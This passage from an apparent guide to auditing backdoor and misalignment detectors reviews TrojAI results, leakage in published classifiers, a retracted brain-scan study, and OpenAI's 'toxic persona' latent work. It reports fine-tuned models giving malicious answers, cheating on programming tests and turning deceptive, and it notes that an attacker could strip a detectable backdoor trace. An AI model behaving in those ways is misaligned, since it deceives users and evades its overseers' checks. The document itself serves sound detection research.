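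Cross-validated scores predicted validation scores fairly well. The correlation between them was 0.84 across 18,060 classifiers and 0.95 across 13 candidates, one per endpoint, that the consortium had picked from the nominated classifiers before validation. Most of the candidates still scored lower on the validation samples than in cross-validation. For some teams the gap was very large, and the consortium traced several of these cases to selecting features on all the data.

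The high correlations should not reassure an auditor too much, because a correlation does not reflect a uniform drop in performance. If every classifier scored 0.2 lower on new samples, the correlation would still be 1. The mix of easy and impossible endpoints also raises the correlation, because any sensible method will score high on sex and near zero on random labels, both internally and externally. An auditor with a single type of backdoor has only one endpoint. The consortium itself concluded that every classifier needs at least one external validation, and warned that a validation set becomes part of the training data once someone revises the method and tests it there again.

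The controls also revealed wrong labels. For eight neuroblastoma patients, the classifiers predicted the opposite of their recorded sex every time. The consortium rechecked the eight records and found that three listed the wrong sex. A model that every audit classifier gets wrong may also be mislabeled, but the auditor should record the original score before investigating.

An organiser of a similar exercise with trained models could easily copy the controls. The random labels take no extra work. For the easy endpoint, the organiser could train half of the models for twice as long and ask the teams to tell the two halves apart.

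### TrojAI's hidden test sets

The nearest equivalent for AI models is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams submitted their detectors as software. The evaluators ran every detector on a hidden test set and published the scores on a leaderboard. They also ran the best detectors on a second hidden set, the holdout set.

The second set guards against overfitting that a hidden test set alone cannot prevent. Suppose the test set has 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, and a team submits 50 useless detectors whose errors are independent. Each detector's AUC on the test set varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058, so the best of the 50 will typically score about 0.63. The same detector will average 0.5 on the holdout set. By keeping the submission with the best leaderboard score, the team has tuned its detector to the test set without ever seeing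 a test model.

Reese and colleagues checked for overfitting in the fourth round (February 2021), in which the models classified images. They ran the detectors on the training, test and holdout sets and plotted each team's submissions over time. A detector that had memorised its training models would do much better on them than on either hidden set, while one that had adapted to the leaderboard would do much better on the test set than on the holdout set.

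Overfitting to the training models was common. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets (test and holdout). Its fifth did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden sets to reach the round's target. Another team's last submission also did worse on the training models and better on the hidden sets. Scores on the test set were not much better than scores on the holdout set, so repeated submission had not led to overfitting to the leaderboard.

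This result is encouraging, but it covers only one round, and the published graphs show only a few teams' submissions. The test and holdout sets belonged to the same round, so the result is not evidence about models from other sources.

To find out how specialised the detectors were, the evaluators ran those from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. All three concerned image classification, so the detectors could at least process one another's models. This summary covers the teams that did well in their own round:

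| Team | Submitted in round | On round 2 models | On round 3 models | On round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | 2 | good | slight success | poor |
| | 3 | good for several detectors | good | poor |
| | 4 | good for some detectors | fair for some detectors | good |
| SRI | 2 | good | slight success | slight success |
| | 3 | slight success | fairly good | slight success |
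| | 4 | poor | poor | good |
| ARM and UC San Diego | 3 | poor | good | poor |

Most detectors transferred badly. The evaluators count the first team as a success for the programme because its later detectors worked on a wider range of models. But a team in round 4 could already know the models from rounds 2 and 3, so good results on those models are not an external test. Only later rounds test a detector on models its makers could not have anticipated, and no team had more than slight success on them. The differences between consecutive rounds were also small compared with those an auditor would meet in practice, because the same organisers made all the models for the same kind of task.

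In the programme's overall conclusions, Reese and colleagues similarly report that methods that work on one type of AI, such as image recognition, often fail on another, such as language processing. The general idea behind a method could carry over, but adapting it to each new domain took the teams a lot of work.

They also conclude that analysing weights is fast and works best on small models for which the auditor has reference models. Its effectiveness "degrades significantly" on large, complex architectures because the trace of the backdoor becomes too faint to distinguish statistically. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly as the models grew, but it takes far more computation. They consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, since there are too many possible inputs to search and an attacker can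 use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

The conclusion about size may not fully apply to adapters, because a backdoor's trace in an adapter does not have to stand out among billions of unrelated weights. For example, Sun and colleagues' classifier worked on adapters for a 7B model, although Lelle's best statistic did not.

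## Judging a published detection claim

Most people who read that a classifier detects flawed models almost perfectly cannot rerun the work, because they only sometimes have the code and rarely have the models. They can still find most of the problems that inflate a score by asking six questions.

### Six questions

| Question | Sign of trouble | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many independent models are in each class? | The paper counts prompts or activations, or many fine-tunes of a few parents | A list of every model with its base, maker, recipe and seed |
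| 2. What else differs between the classes? | The clean models are untouched base models, or come from another source or period | Training logs, and the score of a classifier that sees only those logs |
| 3. Which models influenced the features, settings and threshold? | The researchers chose features first and split the models afterwards | Code that repeats every choice inside each training part, or test models that played no part in any choice |
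| 4. How many versions did the researchers try? | The results cover one layer or one statistic, with no reason given for it | Scores for every version, and a permutation test that repeats the whole search |
| 5. How many test models does each error rate come from? | A percentage without a count | The counts for each class, from which a reader can work out the exact interval |
| 6. Who made the test models? | The same team made the training and test models in the same way | The score of a frozen classifier on another team's models |

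Trouble with any of the first four can make a near-perfect score meaningless. The last two determine how much a sound score is worth.

Questions 1 and 5 require only counting. If researchers run 20,000 prompts through 12 models and report 99% accuracy at telling flawed models from clean ones, they have 12 examples. Question 3 takes closer reading. If a paper includes a sentence such as "we used the layer with the clearest separation", the reader should check the code to see whether the researchers used the test models to pick that layer.

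A reader who cannot answer the first four questions has no good reason to rely on the score and should ask the researchers. A missing answer does not prove that the researchers made a mistake, and neither does a perfect score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, got perfect scores on separate test adapters, which luck cannot explain.

### How common the mistakes are

Cancer research has the best figures. Dupuy and Simon (2007), in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome*, collected 90 studies that linked gene activity to patients' survival, relapse or response to treatment. About two thirds of the studies had fewer than 50 patients. Dupuy and Simon examined the 42 studies from 2004 in detail and found at least one of three basic mistakes in 21 of them:

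| Mistake | Studies with this type of analysis | Studies with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate, unclear or unstated correction for the number of genes tested | 23 | 9 |
| Grouping patients by genes chosen for their link to the outcome, then presenting the groups as a discovery | 28 | 13 |
| Estimating accuracy on patients who had influenced the classifier | 28 | 12 |

The second mistake, using the labels to choose features before clustering or plotting, produces convincing pictures. Dupuy and Simon generated random values for 10,000 genes in 50 imaginary patients and labelled half of the patients as responding to treatment. When they clustered the patients by all the genes, the clusters were unrelated to the labels. When they used only the genes that differed between the two groups, the patients fell into two clusters that matched the labels well. A scatter plot that separates clean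 from backdoored models is equally worthless as evidence if the researchers used the labels to choose which features to plot.

The third mistake, letting the test patients' outcomes into the earlier steps, occurred in 12 of the 13 cross-validated studies and in none of the 15 studies with a separate test set. The word "cross-validated" in an abstract should therefore not reassure a reader. The separate test sets were often small, however. Half of them had 25 patients or fewer, and the smallest had four.

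The mistakes were less common in more prestigious journals, but still appeared in 10 of 20 articles in journals with an impact factor between 6 and 10. Many articles contained several analyses, so a mistake in one did not necessarily invalidate the rest. But *On the impoverishment of scientific education* argues that the true share of flawed studies is above 50%, because many studies calculate their error estimates correctly but in conditions where the method is unreliable. In 2010, Simon and Jyothi Subramanian reviewed 16 studies of gene signatures for lung cancer and again found serious problems in design and analysis, according to ecancer's *Gene expression based prognostic signatures in lung cancer*.

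Leakage is common outside medicine too. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) searched for reviews that had found leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their later essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* raises the count to about 650 and reports that in many fields, systematic searches find leakage in most of the studies sampled. For the thesis *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* (2025), a Princeton student used language models to search for more such reviews. The search doubled the number of papers known to be affected and pointed to thousands more.

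These totals have grown mainly because people have looked harder for leaks, and the totals do not measure the share of all papers that have one. The reviewed fields are also not a random sample, since researchers are more likely to review a field they already distrust. Still, leakage is common enough that a reader should check for it before considering other explanations of a high score.

### Checklists

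Several groups have turned such experience into checklists. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that a study of a medical prediction model should report. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge the risk of bias in such a study, with questions about its participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. REFORMS (2024), which Kapoor, Narayanan and others wrote for any science that uses machine learning, has 32 questions, including a group on leakage.

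Many of the items apply to trained models once "patient" becomes "model":

| Item in the checklists | What a study of an audit classifier should report |
|---|---|
| Source of participants and reasons for excluding any | Base models, makers and recipes, and every model dropped, with the reason |
| How the researchers determined the outcome, and whether they knew the predictors | How they checked that flawed models show the flaw, and whether they had already seen the classifier's scores |
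| Justification of the sample size | Why this number of models should be enough |
| Missing data | Failed training runs and files the software could not read |
| Dependence between training and test data | Shared parents, datasets and seeds |
| The complete prediction model | Features, coefficients, threshold, reference weights and code |

The medical checklists' items on fairness between groups of patients have no direct counterpart in backdoor detection. The checklists also do not need to cover whether a classifier still works when an attacker knows about it, because a disease does not change to evade a test. A backdoor detection study should address this as well.

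Dupuy and Simon's checklist has 40 items, some stricter than common practice in AI research. For example, researchers should report the results of every classifier they tried and use the test set only once. According to another item, testing a few extra samples adds nothing to a properly cross-validated result.

A result can still be wrong when its checklist is complete, because researchers can describe a leak accurately without recognising it as one. But the checklist makes the leak easier for others to find.

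### A brain scan for suicidal thoughts

In 2017, Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues reported that a classifier could identify young adults with suicidal thoughts from their brain activity. They scanned 17 people who had such thoughts and 17 who did not, while each person thought about 30 words, including "death", "carefree" and "praise". They trained a naive Bayes classifier on 33 people, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. It classified 31 of the 34 people (91%) correctly.

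The first question is easy to answer here because the 34 people were separate individuals. The second is harder. On a standard depression questionnaire, the people with suicidal thoughts scored 12 on average and the others less than 1, so the classifier might have detected depression in general. The team adjusted for this and other differences, and the accuracy rose slightly, but such an adjustment is unreliable when the two groups' scores barely overlap.

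The main problem lies in the answer to the third question. The classifier used only six of the 30 words and five brain locations, which the team found by a stepwise search that added the most useful word or location at each step. Choosing six words this way means comparing 165 options. If the search judges each option by how well it separates all 34 people, data from the person held out for testing has already influenced the choice of features.

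The same habit is plainer in the paper's second classifier, which used traces of four emotions in the brain activity. The team chose those four from nine, one of 126 possible combinations, partly because they gave the highest accuracy.

The reported p-value, below one in a million, did not rule out overfitting. Random guessing would classify at least 31 of 34 people correctly about four times in ten million, which fits the published figure, but that calculation assumes the classifier was fixed in advance. A permutation test that repeated the whole search for words and locations would have given a fair comparison.

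Even without a leak, the small sample leaves the accuracy uncertain. The exact 95% interval for 31 correct out of 34 is 76% to 98%, and it doesn't include the extra variation from cross-validation.

Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) reports that researchers questioned the small sample soon after the paper was published. In a formal critique, Dukart and colleagues (2021) called for strict nested cross-validation and, ideally, replication on held-out data. Just's team defended its method but acknowledged the limits of the sample.

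Timothy Verstynen, also at Carnegie Mellon, had meanwhile picked the study as an example for a data science course. The team's description of its feature selection made him suspect that information from the held-out people had reached the classifier. The team had released its code and some of its data after the earlier criticism, so he and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania could check. Kording could not reproduce the result. The team learned of these concerns in April 2020, and that summer Verstynen and Kording submitted a critique to the journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*.

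Just and colleagues retracted the paper in April 2023. While revising their reply to the critique, they had confirmed that the accuracy was too high because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". By then, other papers had cited the study 134 times. Simon Eickhoff, who co-wrote the 2021 critique, told Retraction Watch that he would have preferred to leave the paper online with the criticisms.

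The retraction showed that 91% was an overestimate, but not that the brain scans contained no signal. A larger study by the same group gives a better idea of how strong any signal is. *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the classifier was 57% to 61% accurate in a study of 89 people with suicidal thoughts and 65 without. Dolan calls this moderate but reliable. However, labelling everyone as having suicidal thoughts would be right for 58% of these people, so the figure means little unless the team corrected for the unequal groups. The team also excluded 77 others, a third of those it started with, because their minds had wandered in the scanner. The new study did not test the 2017 classifier, since it used different words and concentrated on brain regions linked to thinking about oneself.

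### Persona latents

The second case is harder to judge because the study has strengths. In early 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. They reported that one of the autoencoder's latents perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

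The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each field they produced correct answers, subtly wrong answers and obviously wrong ones, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set. They also fine-tuned copies on secure and insecure code. To measure misalignment, they gave each model 44 prompts and had a grader count the malicious answers.

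The latent came out of a search in three steps:

1. The team ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents by how much their activation on the 44 prompts had risen after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models. It kept the top 1,000.
2. It activated each of the 1,000 artificially in the original GPT-4o, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. It adjusted the strength for each of the 40, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

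The strongest of the ten latents had ranked tenth in the first step. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it "toxic persona".

The plot that shows the perfect separation covers the same families of models. With one model for each training set, the collection looks like this:

| Training data | Label | Models | Used to rank the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
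| Obviously wrong advice | misaligned | 8 | yes |
| Insecure code | misaligned | 1 | yes |
| Subtly wrong advice | misaligned | 8 | no |
| Correct advice | aligned | 8 | no |
| Secure code | aligned | 1 | no |

That makes 17 misaligned models and nine aligned ones. The team trained three copies of each with different random seeds for its main measurements of misalignment, but copies that share their training data add little, and the 44 prompts add no examples. The team also found that a single prompt was enough to tell the classes apart, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing scores about 0.65 on this measure with these class sizes. The team labelled the result "in-distribution", meaning it applies to models like those already analysed.

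The nine models used to rank the latents therefore appear to be among those classified with the latent. Their scores are high partly because the ranking selected latents that had risen in these same models.

The other 17 allow a fairer test, because neither the subtly wrong models nor the aligned ones were used to rank the latents. If the latent were useless and the 17 models independent, the chance of it placing all eight misaligned models above all nine aligned ones would be 1 in 24,310. Models from the same field share their questions, so a stricter calculation swaps labels only between the two models for each field. That gives 1 in 256, so luck is not a good explanation for the separation. The team also found that ranking by a single misaligned model produced the same top latents, so the choice of the nine mattered little.

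Aligned and misaligned models in the same field also learned from the same questions and nearly always the same number of examples, so neither the topic nor the amount of training explains the difference. But GPT-4o wrote all the wrong advice on request, and the latent might respond to something typical of text produced that way.

The team's further experiments suggest that this matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including vulnerable code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Some of the resulting models gave answers that the grader counted as misaligned, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in them. The team believes this is a different effect, because harmless human data caused it almost as often and the models were also becoming incoherent. That is plausible, but an auditor who wants to find every model that gives harmful answers would still have to count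 these models as missed.

In other experiments, the latent became more active when only 5% of the training examples were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong examples for health advice and 75% for code. Whether the rise at 5% is an early warning or a false alarm depends on whether the auditor wants to find bad training data or bad behaviour. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tests is a clearer case. It also scored zero on the main test, but its latent was more active than in a comparison model that did not cheat. Other tests showed that the cheating model had become more deceptive, so the latent reflected a change that the main test had missed.

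The detector's error rates remain almost unknown. It produced no false positives among nine aligned models, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as 34%. It also caught all eight misaligned models outside the ranking, yet could still miss up to 37% of such models. These limits assume a threshold set in advance and apply only to fine-tunes of GPT-4o made with the same kinds of data. Wang and colleagues limit the claim of perfect separation to the models they examined, but readers can easily drop that condition when they repeat the claim.

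### What steering adds

The best evidence in the OpenAI study comes from steering, which changes the latent directly, rather than from classifying models. At each word, the team added a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations in the model's middle layer, then graded the answers. They kept the change weak enough that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

Pushing the latent up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and pushing it down made the misaligned models less misaligned. Each model serves as its own control because the steered and unsteered versions have the same weights and training, so a confound between two groups of models can't explain the difference. The number of models also matters much less, because the team compares answers and can collect as many as it likes.

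The team picked the ten latents because steering with them strongly affected GPT-4o, so the measured effect is probably somewhat exaggerated. Pushing the latents down in the misaligned models is a better test, because the selection seems to have relied only on pushing them up in the original model.

A further experiment helps explain why fine-tuning activates the latent. When the team increased the latent's activation in the original GPT-4o, the model became better at predicting the wrong answers in every set of incorrect advice, and worse at predicting the correct answers in almost every set of correct advice. Training on wrong advice therefore rewards the model for activating the latent, which also produces the malicious behaviour.

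These experiments support the claim that this direction can produce misaligned answers in GPT-4o and contributes to them in the fine-tuned models, but they do not show that it is the only route. The other nine latents had similar effects, and in the cheating model, two further latents, linked to deception and to descriptions of crimes, were among the strongest at producing that model's particular faults. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that neural networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, and cites work in which researchers using causal methods found explanations even for random networks. If a model became misaligned through another pathway, its toxic persona latent might not change.

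Steering experiments also cannot measure a detector's error rate. Suppose the latent drives the bad behaviour in every misaligned model, but also becomes active in one in five harmless models fine-tuned to write crime novels. The steering results would not change, but the detector would wrongly flag 20% of these harmless models. To measure the error rate, the team would have to fix the latent, the prompts and a threshold, and then test models that other people had fine-tuned for many different purposes.

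A feature can be a reliable sign of a backdoor without helping to cause it. For example, a backdoor might leave a harmless but consistent mark on some weights, which a classifier could use. An auditor who has a model organism with a known trigger can test whether a feature matters to the backdoor by removing the part of the weight change that carries the feature, then trying the trigger again. If the backdoor stops working while the model's other abilities survive, the feature is probably part of the mechanism, and an attacker may find it hard to avoid. If the backdoor still works, the feature is at most a by-product, and an attacker who learns of it could remove it in the same way.
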